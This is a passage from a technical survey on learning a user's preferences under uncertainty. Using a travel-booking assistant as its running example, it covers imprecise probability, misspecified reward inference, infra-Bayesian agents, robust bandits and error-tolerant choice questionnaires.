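An assistant certain that q = 1 would open the form and expect 12.6. An assistant that uses the whole range of q and follows Gamma-maximin will book A after either tick, because either tick lowers D's lower expectation to −1.8. It can foresee this, so it expects 7 from opening the form and 8.2 from leaving it closed. It therefore declines a free answer, and would give up to 1.2 to avoid seeing it.

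Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld published cases in 2008 in which an agent would pay to avoid information. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, analyse one in which a bet wins 3 if a marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The marble comes from one of two urns that together hold equal numbers of black and white marbles. The bet has an expected value of 1 until the agent learns which urn the marble came from, after which it ranges from −1 to 3. An agent that follows Gamma-maximin would pay up to 1 not to be told.

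E-admissibility and maximality give a milder result, allowing the assistant either to open the form or to leave it closed. After either tick, both rules allow either A or D, so the assistant cannot predict which trip it will book. Under q = 1, opening the form could have an expected reward of 2.6, 7, 8.2 or 12.6, depending on those later choices. Some of these values are above the 8.2 from leaving it closed and some are below, so neither option is clearly better.

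Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires an agent to avoid free evidence. After each answer, the rule still permits any option that is best under some distribution in the set, so by Good's theorem the possible results of asking always include one that is at least as good as not asking. They conclude that a rational agent may sometimes avoid free evidence, but that no acceptable rule should demand it. They also argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs can do better.

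But an assistant still has to book something, and how it chooses among the permitted options can bring the problem back. If it picks the one with the best worst case, as Levi's full theory allows, it will book A after either tick. Since it can foresee this, it should again leave the form closed.

A different tie-breaker avoids the problem. The assistant notes which trip it would book without asking, and after the answer it switches only to an option that is better under every distribution in its set. Asking can therefore never lower the expected reward under any of these distributions. In the example, the assistant opens the form and still books D, so it loses nothing. The drawback is that two assistants with the same beliefs and options may book different trips because they started from different defaults. Bradley and Steele's analysis excludes such rules because it assumes that each choice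 depends only on the options available at the time.

The assistant could also look for another question that would help it interpret the tick. If it first asks something to which it knows the answer, it can find out which version of the form the user had, and the tick then reveals the user's taste. Opening the form is then worth 12.6 under every distribution, and even under Gamma-maximin the assistant should ask both questions. An assistant should therefore evaluate questions in groups before it decides not to ask one of them.

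### Sets that never narrow

Thin evidence can also call for a set so wide that new evidence doesn't change it, a problem called inertia. Suppose that all users are either comfort-lovers with w = 0.9 or bargain-hunters with w = 0.1, and that they answer "A or B?" wrongly 10% of the time. Each answer of "A" multiplies the odds that the user is a comfort-lover by 9. But if the set starts with every probability from 0 to 1 that the user is a comfort-lover, it still contains them all afterwards. Probabilities of 0 and 1 don't change, and the others rise but still cover every value in between.

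With this set, an assistant that follows Gamma-maximin still books C, the compromise, even after the user answers "A" a thousand times, because the lower expectation of C is 5.1 and that of A is 1. No answer can change the booking, so the assistant would not ask any question that took the user any effort.

A slightly narrower set solves this problem. If the probability that the user is a comfort-lover starts between 0.01 and 0.99, two answers of "A" raise the lower limit to 0.45 and a third raises it to 0.88, and the assistant then switches to A. Walley similarly regards the widest possible set as a trivial model of complete ignorance, with little practical use, but says that sets close to it can lead to reasonable conclusions.

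The earlier rule that drops distributions with a low likelihood also works, even if the set initially ranges from 0 to 1. With α = 0.1, the rule drops nothing after the first "A". After the second "A", it drops every distribution that started below about 0.09, and the lower limit rises from 0 to 0.89.

Inertia is harder to avoid when the agent is uncertain about a chance. Suppose the user has a fixed chance of choosing comfort on each trip, and has chosen it on 500 of 1,000 trips. If the set contains every prior over that chance, the probability that the user chooses comfort next time still ranges from 0 to 1. Joyce accepts this result for a coin an agent knows nothing about, writing that "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance".

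For people who disagree, Joyce also suggests excluding priors that start with extreme expectations or that rule out whole intervals of chances. Vallinder proves that this is not enough. Suppose every prior must start with an expected chance between 0.1 and 0.9. One of them could start at 0.89 and carry as much weight as a million observed trips. After the 1,000 real trips, its expected chance is still about 0.89. For any record of trips and any value between 0.1 and 0.9, the set contains a prior resistant enough to evidence that its expected chance ends up at that value.

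The remedy that does work is to limit stubbornness. The priors in Vallinder's proof are beta distributions, each of which acts like a number of imaginary earlier trips. If no prior counts for more than s imaginary trips, then after y comfortable choices in n real trips the expected chance lies between

y / (n + s) and (y + s) / (n + s)

The width of this range is s / (n + s), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With s = 2, a record of 7 comfortable choices in 10 trips gives a range from 0.58 to 0.75, and 500 in 1,000 gives a range from 0.499 to 0.501.

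Someone has to choose s, and an agent with no evidence has no grounds for preferring 2 to 20. Vallinder raises this problem against Joyce's whole position. If an agent starts with no evidence and its first set must contain every distribution that the evidence has not excluded, its range will be as wide as possible for almost every factual question. Inertia then affects nearly everything the agent might want to learn. To avoid inertia, the agent has to choose its set partly subjectively, which gives up much of the advantage Joyce claimed over choosing a prior subjectively. A precise Bayesian can also adopt a stubborn prior but doesn't have to, and any single beta distribution will eventually approach the truth. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the same dilemma, in which beliefs that reflect only the evidence get stuck and the ways of freeing them seem to go beyond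 the evidence.

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, defends imprecise belief against this charge. He argues that a rational agent should avoid sure losses, be able to learn from relevant evidence, and not be swayed by irrelevant differences in how someone presents a problem. He finds that precise probability does not fully meet these standards, that credal sets do better, and that a large class of credal sets is not subject to inertia.

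The dilemma is less serious for a travel company than for a philosopher who wants belief to rest on evidence alone. The company can set s from its records, much as it could set ε, by checking how quickly earlier customers' choices became predictable, and it doesn't have to choose a single prior for each new customer.

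## When the true preferences are outside the hypothesis space

A learner can only choose among the hypotheses in its space, however it represents its uncertainty, and real people seldom match any of them exactly. The travel assistant's user may dread an airport that the model leaves out, or want different things on different trips. After enough answers from such a user, a posterior can concentrate on a false description of them, while a feasible set can become empty.

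### Where the posterior ends up

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to a posterior as data accumulate when no hypothesis is true. Under certain conditions, all of its probability ends up on a fixed set of hypotheses. These are the ones whose predictions are closest to the data in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If answers really occur with probabilities p(y) and hypothesis h predicts p_h(y), the divergence is

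KL(p ‖ p_h) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / p_h(y)]

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) covers the case of a finite list of hypotheses. If every hypothesis has a positive prior probability and a finite divergence, and one hypothesis has a smaller divergence than all the others, the posterior probability of that hypothesis tends to 1. Each answer changes the log odds between two hypotheses by, on average, the difference between their divergences, so the odds in favor of the one with the smaller divergence grow exponentially, even if the difference is small. The divergence compares predicted answers, not rewards, and the hypothesis with the smallest divergence can still be far from the truth.

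Suppose the travel assistant again allows for only comfort-lovers (w = 0.9) and bargain-hunters (w = 0.1), with a 10% error rate, so in its model a user picks A either 90% or 10% of the time. The real user picks A 450 times in 1,000. Each answer changes the odds by a factor of 9, and there are 100 more "B"s than "A"s, so an assistant that began with even odds now has odds of 9^100, or about 10^95, to 1 in favour of a bargain-hunter. Yet a bargain-hunter would have picked A only about 100 times. Both types fit the answers badly, but the bargain-hunter fits slightly better, with a divergence of 0.41 compared with 0.63 for the comfort-lover.

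How much the user loses depends on their true preferences. A nearly indifferent user with w = 0.49, who follows the logistic model with β = 1, would produce this record. The assistant books B and expects a reward of 9, but the user gets 5.1, a little less than the 5.49 from C. Another user might want comfort only on work trips, which make up 45% of their trips. On those trips, B is worth 1 to them instead of 9. The two users give the same number of each answer, so the assistant has the same posterior for both.

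If the user picks A exactly half the time, the two types are equally close and the posterior never converges. After 1,000 answers, it has a 92% probability of favouring one type by more than 6,000 to 1, and which type it favours is random. Biologists encounter this problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) finds that when several models are nearly equally wrong, Bayesian model selection tends to support one of them with high confidence.

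The closest hypothesis can also depend on what the learner asks. A user might always want the cheaper trip unless it passes through one particular airport. If B, the cheaper trip, passes through that airport in 60% of the questions, the user picks A 60% of the time and the assistant becomes certain the user is a comfort-lover. If B passes through it in 40% of them, the assistant becomes certain the user is a bargain-hunter. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose own actions shape their data. Their posteriors concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit the mix of actions taken so far, so a learner that changes its questions as its beliefs change can also change which hypotheses it is converging toward.

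### The same answers with sets

An assistant with the same two types and an error-free response model would rule out the bargain-hunter when the user first answered "A" and the comfort-lover when the user first answered "B". Its feasible set would then be empty. If it started with every w from 0 to 1, the set would still become empty, but not until the user chose A or B over C.

An empty set is a clear sign that some assumption is false, and a posterior never gives such a sign. But an empty set doesn't show which assumption is false or help the assistant book a trip, and one mistaken answer can empty the set even when the model fits the user well. A set that isn't empty doesn't prove that the model is good either, because answers to polyhedral questions never empty it.

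The assistant could instead use a single, vaguer hypothesis: the user's chance of picking A is somewhere between 10% and 90% and may change from one question to the next. The 450 answers of "A" don't rule out this hypothesis, and it is true of the real user. But it is so vague that even after 1,000 answers, the chance of another "A" still ranges from 10% to 90%. If the assistant attributes these rates to a changing mix of its two types, the mean of w ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and Gamma-maximin again selects C.

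If the assistant also assumes that the chance is constant, it can learn much more. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on rates from 10% to 90% would estimate the rate at about 45%, give or take 3 percentage points. This improvement comes from adding hypotheses and doesn't require a set-based representation.

### Which errors about behaviour do harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which false response models still lead a learner to the right reward function. Their learner has unlimited data and considers every possible reward function, unlike the assistant with two types. They call an error harmless if every reward function the learner could infer has the same best plans as the true one. They consider only errors that produce behaviour the learner's model allows, so the learner cannot detect the error from the data.

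By this standard, the logistic model is robust to a lot of misspecification, because the person only has to take every action sometimes and the best action most often. Someone with a fixed 10% error rate meets this condition. If the learner must also rank all the other plans correctly, the person has to follow the logistic formula exactly, although the learner may be wrong about β. Many feasible sets depend on the assumption that the person behaves optimally, which is not robust to any misspecification.

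None of the standard models is robust to an error about how the person discounts later rewards or about how actions affect the world, because many different reward functions explain the same behaviour. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. For any function Φ, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ doesn't change behaviour, because the additions cancel from one step to the next. But if the person's discount factor is really γ′, an amount (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) is left over at each step. With γ = 0.99, γ′ = 0.98 and Φ = 1,000 in some state, the false reward for reaching that state is 10.

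In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct plans, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023. They measure error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all plans identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Even a very small mistake about discounting or the effects of actions rules out a guarantee that the error will be below 0.5. Reward functions that are almost completely opposed can also produce almost the same observed behaviour.

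Part of this sensitivity arises because Skalse and Abate's measure of error ignores the size of the rewards. Under the logistic model with β = 1, a user with w = 0.501 picks A over B 50.5% of the time, and one with w = 0.499 does so 49.5% of the time. The two users rank A and B in opposite orders, but confusing them loses only 0.02 in reward. The results about discounting matter for learners that watch people carry out long plans, but not for one-off questions such as "A or B?", which involve no later rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that a narrower class of reward functions might avoid some of the worst cases, but the class would have to contain the true reward function.

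### Wrong assumptions about the alternatives

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

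The same mistake can reverse the travel assistant's conclusion. Suppose a user who cares only about comfort (w = 1) visits a website that shows only B and C, and picks C. The table shows what an assistant that models the user's choices as error-free infers under three assumptions about the menu.

| Menu the assistant assumes | Values of w that fit the choice of C |
|---|---|
| B and C (correct) | above about 0.45 |
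| A, B and C | about 0.45 to 0.56 |
| A and C | below about 0.56 |

Assuming either wrong menu rules out the true value of w. The last menu is worse because C is the trip on it that this user likes least, and the assistant takes the choice of C as evidence that the user wants to save money. If the website keeps showing the same two trips, later answers will be consistent with this conclusion and the feasible set will not become empty.

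Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four small simulated worlds where a robot crosses a grid with patches of lava. They compared a robot that assumed the wrong set of demonstrations with one that knew which demonstrations the person could have given. In the typical run, the mistake caused no loss because the robot's best plan stayed the same, but the average loss varied widely with the type of mistake. When the robot's assumed set included every demonstration really available plus something better, the average loss was 0.23. When it also left out some of the real alternatives, the average loss was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many alternatives rather than too few.

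The paper also proves that the average loss is zero if the person would give the same demonstration whichever of the two sets they have, and if swapping the real set with the assumed one produces an equally likely case. Every harmful mistake then has an equally likely counterpart that helps by the same amount.

### When two sources of evidence conflict

What people say often conflicts with what they do. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a traveller called Alice who asks for the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. Her request suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, while her past bookings suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Four flights are available: 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6 and 1 hour for $9.

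The usual Bayesian method multiplies the likelihoods of the two sources. If each source reports Alice's true weights with normally distributed errors, the combined estimate is −5 for both weights and the assistant books the $2 flight. The spread of this posterior depends only on the assumed size of the errors, so it would be just as narrow if the sources had agreed, and the posterior doesn't show the conflict. A set-based learner that required both sources to be right would have no reward function left. One that kept both reported reward functions would also book the $2 flight, under either maximin or minimax regret. But its set would still show that the best flight is either the cheapest or the shortest, which is a reason to ask Alice.

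When two reward functions conflict, Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a broader distribution over reward functions. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates a record of behaviour in which part comes from an agent following the first reward function and the rest from an agent following the second. It then finds one reward function that explains the whole record, and repeats the process with different proportions of each agent's behaviour. They prove that following any reward function in the resulting distribution is at least as good for the person as following the worse of the two originals.

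This guarantee is weak if both sources are wrong in the same way. In a simulated kitchen, one source strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours avocado toast, and both slightly favour pasta. Cake and toast need dough, while pasta needs plain flour. The method makes dough, which is sensible if the person wants either cake or toast. A variant that allows each weight to be wrong separately saves the flour, because the person might want neither. No method can both make the dough and save the flour, so the designer has to decide how far to trust what the sources agree on.

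### Repairs and checks for a posterior

A common repair is to make the posterior respond less to each answer. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P_η(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)^η P(R)

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the prior never changes. With η = 0.01, the 450 answers of "A" in 1,000 would give odds of 9 to 1 for the bargain-hunter instead of 10^95 to 1. But a fixed η only delays false certainty, because after 100,000 answers in the same proportion the odds would again be 10^95 to 1.

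Tempering helps more when the posterior misses even the closest hypothesis. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where the usual conditions for Berk's result are not enough. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows a simple case by simulation. Half of the data points lie exactly at zero, and the others scatter around a flat line. The learner considers polynomials of up to degree 50 and wrongly assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line is in its hypothesis space and is the closest hypothesis, but with 100 data points the posterior gives more weight to wavy curves that predict badly. In the paper's main experiments, the posterior shifted to still more complicated models as data was added.

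Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η by testing how well posteriors based on earlier data predict the next data point. In this example it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did about as well as ordinary Bayes. SafeBayes selects a small η only if the ordinary posterior stays spread over many hypotheses, so it would probably not choose a small one in the travel example, where the posterior quickly settles on one type. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often such failures occur in real data.

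Another repair is to average the posteriors from many resampled copies of the data. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) shows that this makes strong support for the wrong model much less likely. With 450 answers of "A" in 1,000, the averaged probability of a comfort-lover is about 1 in 1,400. This is a more reasonable measure of how reliably the data favour one type over the other, but it still does not show that both types are wrong.

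The assistant can find that out only by comparing its predictions with the answers. A bargain-hunter would pick A about 100 times in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so 450 is 37 standard deviations away. Freedman and colleagues suggest a similar check for robots, in which the robot falls back on a safe default plan if a person does something that is impossible under its model.

Such checks can't detect a false hypothesis that predicts the answers correctly. A user who always picks A because B requires changing planes at an airport they dread gives the same answers as a user who values comfort and never makes mistakes in answering. To tell the two apart, the assistant would need to ask about a cheap trip that avoids the airport.

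### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, starts from the idea that a learner without a complete, true hypothesis may still have a true partial one. Each hypothesis is a credal set containing every distribution that agrees with what the hypothesis specifies. For example, a hypothesis might specify that a user likes at least 60% of the comfortable trips the assistant books, without specifying anything about cheap trips or about what makes a particular trip a success. Under each hypothesis, the agent values a plan by its lower expectation.

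*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to combine hypotheses. If the agent has good grounds for prior probabilities, it takes a weighted average of the lower expectations. Otherwise, it uses the lowest value among the hypotheses.

The updating rule differs from the generalised Bayes rule in that the agent also records, for each distribution in the set, the reward its plan would have earned if it had observed something else. This corrects the behaviour in the earlier example, where a Gamma-maximin assistant refused free information. In that example, the left box on a form meant "I like night travel" with an unknown probability q, and the assistant planned to book D, the night journey, which was worth 8.2 for every q.

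Under the generalised Bayes rule, a left tick made D worth 20q − 1.8, and the assistant switched to A, worth 7. The infra-Bayesian assistant gives each tick its probability of one half and adds what D would have earned after a right tick:

Book D: 0.5(20q − 1.8) + 0.5(18.2 − 20q) = 8.2

Book A: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5(18.2 − 20q) = 12.6 − 10q

The lowest value of booking A is now 2.6, at q = 1, so the assistant keeps to its plan and loses nothing by opening the form. The drawback is that its choice depends on a tick that it did not see. Elga's argument that an agent should care only about the consequences still open to it also applies here.

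### What the regret guarantees require

The clearest guarantees for this kind of learner concern bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees the outcome. Kosoy introduced a version in which each arm has an unknown credal set of outcomes, and later work calls these problems robust bandits. In each round, an imagined adversary may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set. Let V be the highest lower expectation that any arm has under the true hypothesis. Over T rounds,

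regret = T × V − expected total reward

Regret therefore compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

This guarantee requires the class of hypotheses to contain one whose credal sets include the real distribution in every round. That hypothesis can be vague. In the case Kosoy analyses, the hypotheses must also be suitably linear and satisfy a condition called transversality, which prevents a small error in the learner's estimates from causing a large error in the outcomes it considers possible.

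The benchmark also becomes easier to meet when the hypothesis is vaguer. Suppose the true hypothesis is only that the user likes between 40% and 90% of comfortable trips, and every other kind of trip has a lower minimum. The learner is then guaranteed to approach 40% satisfaction. If the user actually likes 80% of comfortable trips, a learner that satisfies them half the time still meets its guarantee.

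*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies how much computation such a learner needs. It gives an efficient algorithm for a linear case in which the possible arms and outcomes each form a ball. For each arm, the learner finds the lowest reward among the outcomes that seem possible, then picks the arm whose lowest reward is highest. It keeps playing that arm until the observed average is too far from what it expected, then updates its estimates.

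Regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, T, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. A simpler version that always plays an arm for a fixed number of rounds has regret of about T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round over 10,000 rounds is about 0.01 for the better algorithm and 0.05 for the simpler one. The language model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement.

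Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means researchers expect no algorithm to solve every large case efficiently. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over three or more outcomes. Learning can be hard even if the agent can easily find the best arm for any given hypothesis. If there are only a few arms, however, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits work. A travel assistant might meet the hard cases if it designs trips from many variable features, but not if it chooses among a handful of trips.

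### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. When each of its hypotheses was a single distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

In the main test, one of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

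| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a bad prior caused, but had about 100 times the regret of the Bayesian agent when most worlds were safe. Its regret still grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

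The experiment is a limited test of misspecification, because both agents' hypothesis spaces included the risky worlds. The Bayesian agent failed because it gave them a prior probability of only 1%. A less extreme prior would probably have prevented the failure. The reported regrets imply that pulling the better-paying arm loses about 9.6 units of reward on average in a risky world, where that arm is trapped, while avoiding it loses 0.4 in a safe one. An agent that maximises expected reward should therefore avoid that arm once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%.

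A second experiment gave the agent only a range for each arm, from 0.3 to 0.7 for one and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the other. The agent always chose the arm with the higher minimum, and would have done so even if the other arm had repeatedly paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could be setting the payments. They also note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose the same arm.

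Neither these experiments nor the work on how much computation robust bandits need deals with human preferences. In both, the agent can tell from each outcome how much reward it has received, whereas a preference learner has to infer the reward from the person's answers or behaviour. A designer could apply robust bandits directly by treating a user's rating after each trip as the reward, but this would assume that the rating measures what the user wants. A more faithful application would need partial hypotheses about how preferences produce answers, and at least one of them would have to be true of the user.

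## Honest mistakes in the answers

Even a user who fits the travel assistant's model exactly can give a wrong answer by accident. The damage depends mainly on whether the response model allows for mistakes.

### What one wrong answer does

Suppose the user's true w is 0.1, so B is worth 9 to them and A is worth 1. The assistant asks "A or B?" and the user taps "A" by mistake. The assistant then repeats the question three times, and the user answers "B" each time. The table compares a set that assumes error-free answers with a posterior that starts from a uniform prior and assumes a 10% error rate.

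| Answers so far | Error-free set for w | Posterior odds that w is below 0.5 | Posterior mean of w | Trip that maximises expected reward | Its true worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 0.70 | A | 1 |
| A, B | 0.5 only | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | C | 5.1 |
| A, B, B | 0.5 only | 9 to 1 | 0.30 | B | 9 |
| A, B, B, B | 0.5 only | 81 to 1 | 0.26 | B | 9 |

The mistake removes the true w from the set, and no later answer can bring it back. The first "B" then removes everything above 0.5, which leaves only 0.5 itself, the point where the user would be indifferent between A and B. The posterior is also wrong at first, but each true answer multiplies the odds by 9, and two are enough to correct the booking.

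The recovery depends on mistakes being independent. A user who has mixed up the labels of the two trips will make the same mistake every time, and the posterior will put nearly all its probability on the wrong half.

Repeating the question emptied the set, which at least showed that something was wrong. An adaptive questionnaire never empties the set, so the mistake goes unnoticed. After the mistaken "A", the assistant offers a choice between A and an imaginary trip worth 7.5 to everyone. The user truthfully picks the imaginary trip, which narrows the range to 0.5–0.75. Two more such questions narrow it to 0.5–0.5625. Maximin, minimax regret and the average over the range now all select C, which is worth 5.1 to this user. Further questions bring the estimate closer to 0.5 but never below it, so the assistant never books B.

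Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues, in *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* (2008), showed this effect with 500 simulated respondents who answered 16 questions each. The estimates from cutting that assumes error-free answers stopped improving after a few questions, while those from a method that tolerates mistakes kept improving. When the simulated respondents made no mistakes, error-free cutting also converged on their true preferences.

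The size of the loss depends on the kind of mistake. Under the logistic model with β = 1, a user with w = 0.1 would wrongly say "A" only about once in 3,000 answers. Most mistakes under that model come from users who are nearly indifferent, such as one with w = 0.45. If the set then shrinks toward 0.5, the assistant books C, which is worth 5.45 to this user, compared with 5.5 for B. A single wrong cut therefore does the most harm when the mistake is a slip whose likelihood doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

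If the questions are fixed in advance, mistakes eventually make the feasible set empty. Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser, in *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*, describe a repair that market researchers use:

1. Find the smallest allowance δ for which some reward function satisfies every answer to within δ.
2. Relax every inequality by δ and take the centre of the resulting set.

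Suppose the user with w = 0.1 wrongly picks A over B and then correctly picks B over C. The first answer implies that w is at least 0.5, and the second implies that it is at most about 0.45. An allowance δ of about 0.32 reconciles them at w = 0.48, so the assistant books C. Ten more correct choices of B over C would not change this estimate, because δ depends on the size of the worst conflict and not on how many answers support each side. A posterior takes the number of answers into account, so repeated correct answers can outweigh a mistake.

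### Simulated questionnaires

Market researchers have compared error-free sets with error-tolerant methods more directly than anyone else. In their 2007 paper, Toubia and colleagues kept the geometry of polyhedral cutting but assumed a fixed error rate, with p as the probability of picking the best of k options. If a question divides the current set evenly, the updated belief is a mixture. It gives a weight of

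(kp − 1) / (k − 1)

to the part of the set that agrees with the answer, and the remaining weight to the whole set, as if the respondent had said nothing. For two options and a 10% error rate, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A user who errs 10% of the time is thus equivalent to one who answers correctly 80% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise.

Each answer doubles the number of pieces in the mixture, because the learner has to consider every combination of answers it might ignore. After 16 questions there are 65,536 combinations, so the program works through the pieces with the largest weights until it reaches a time limit.

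Toubia and colleagues tested the method on 10 sets of 100 simulated respondents, who answered eight questions each. The 16 test conditions varied in how accurate the answers were, how much respondents differed from one another, and how the researcher estimated preferences at the end. Choosing questions with the error model produced significantly better estimates than choosing them with the error-free set in nine conditions, and about equally good estimates in the other seven.

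The error figures suggest that the choice of questions mattered less than how the researcher interpreted the answers. In the table, an error of 0.778 means the typical error in a feature's value was about 78% of the average size of those values.

| Answers | Respondents | Error-free questions and estimate | Error-free questions, error-model estimate | Error-model questions and estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
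| Less accurate | Varied | 0.778 | 0.648 | 0.645 |
| Less accurate | Similar | 0.877 | 0.708 | 0.713 |
| More accurate | Varied | 0.680 | 0.613 | 0.620 |
| More accurate | Similar | 0.702 | 0.623 | 0.633 |

Analysing answers to the same kind of questionnaire with a model that allows for mistakes cut the estimation error by 17% to 19% when answers were less accurate, and by 10% to 11% when they were more accurate. Changing the questions as well made almost no further difference. A company that has already run a questionnaire designed for error-free answers could therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by reanalysing its data. A Bayesian model that pooled all the respondents did better still, with an estimation error of 0.599 for that type of questionnaire when answers were less accurate.

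These simulations assumed perfect pretest information, because Toubia and colleagues calculated the error rate from the population's true average preferences, which a real company would not know. The error-free method had no such advantage. But in a separate check, accuracy hardly changed over a fairly wide range of assumed error rates, and got worse only when the assumed rate was close to zero or so high that choices were almost random. The simulated respondents also followed the logistic model, so the method worked even though its assumption of a fixed error rate was not quite right.

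Abernethy and colleagues tolerate mistakes without a probability model of the answers. Let z_i be the features of the option chosen in question i minus those of the rejected option. Their estimate is the vector of feature values u that minimises

Σ_i (1 − z_i · u)² + λ|u|²

The first term penalises values unless they predict the answers by a clear margin, and the second penalises large values. A wrong answer moves the estimate in the wrong direction but does not rule out any values, so the method resembles a posterior more than a set. Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser show that when respondents give numerical ratings, a penalised fit of this kind selects the most probable values under a Gaussian prior and Gaussian errors.

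In simulations with 16 questions, this method chose significantly better questions than error-free cutting in 10 of 12 conditions and significantly worse questions in one. When the pooled Bayesian model was the estimator, this method's estimates were on average 11.9% better with inaccurate answers and 2.9% better with accurate ones.

Sauré and Vielma represent the belief by a Gaussian distribution and update it with the logistic model. The region of plausible values is an ellipsoid, and each answer shifts and shrinks it without cutting any part of it off. They compared this method with an error-free set and the fixed-error mixture on 100 simulated people in each of four conditions. When answers were inaccurate and people were similar, the error-free set predicted 73% of new choices after 16 questions, the mixture 74% and the Gaussian method 83%.

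Sauré and Vielma reanalysed all the answers with the same full Bayesian model. The error-free set and the mixture both rose to 78%, while the Gaussian method stayed at 83%. About half of the original gap between the error-free set and the Gaussian method therefore came from how the answers were converted into estimates, and the rest came from the questions. Between the fourth and the sixteenth question, the mixture's own estimates became less accurate while those of the full Bayesian model improved. This is probably because the program keeps only some of the pieces, so an error model may help little if the computer can only roughly approximate it.

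The Gaussian method had an advantage in this test because the simulated people came from the kind of population it assumed and followed its response model. It still did best on most measures when Sauré and Vielma gave every method the wrong population average. It predicted market shares less accurately than the others when each method used its own estimates.

### Tests with real respondents

Modelling errors in people's answers had a smaller and less certain advantage with real people. Toubia and colleagues surveyed 2,255 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand for companies that wanted to know whether fine-wine drinkers would accept screw caps. Each person answered two sets of questions designed by different methods, then ranked six cases of wine. Respondents had a 1 in 200 chance of winning a case they had ranked highly, except in Australia, where the law did not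 allow wine as a prize.

The study compared error-free questions with a standard fixed questionnaire, and error-model questions with a questionnaire that researchers had tuned on a pretest. It mostly did not compare the error-free set with the error model directly. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect.

| Respondents | Adaptive questions | Correlation | Rival questionnaire | Correlation |
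|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | Error-free set | 0.468 | Fixed | 0.430 |
| Australia and New Zealand | Error model | 0.483 | Tuned on a pretest | 0.449 |
| United States | Error model | 0.300 | Tuned on a pretest | 0.293 |

Both adaptive methods did better than their rivals, but neither advantage quite reached the usual 5% significance level across all panels. In Australia and New Zealand, the two advantages were about the same size. A programming error assigned 204 Australians to a direct comparison between the error-free set and the error model, in which the error model performed better, but not significantly.

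The study also compared ways of interpreting the answers, using data from all 2,255 people. The average correlation was 0.350 for the centre of the error-free set, 0.366 for the error model and 0.411 for the pooled Bayesian model. The difference between the first two was not significant overall, but it was significant in the larger American panel, whose choices were the hardest to predict. In that panel, the correlation rose from 0.243 to 0.279 with the error model.

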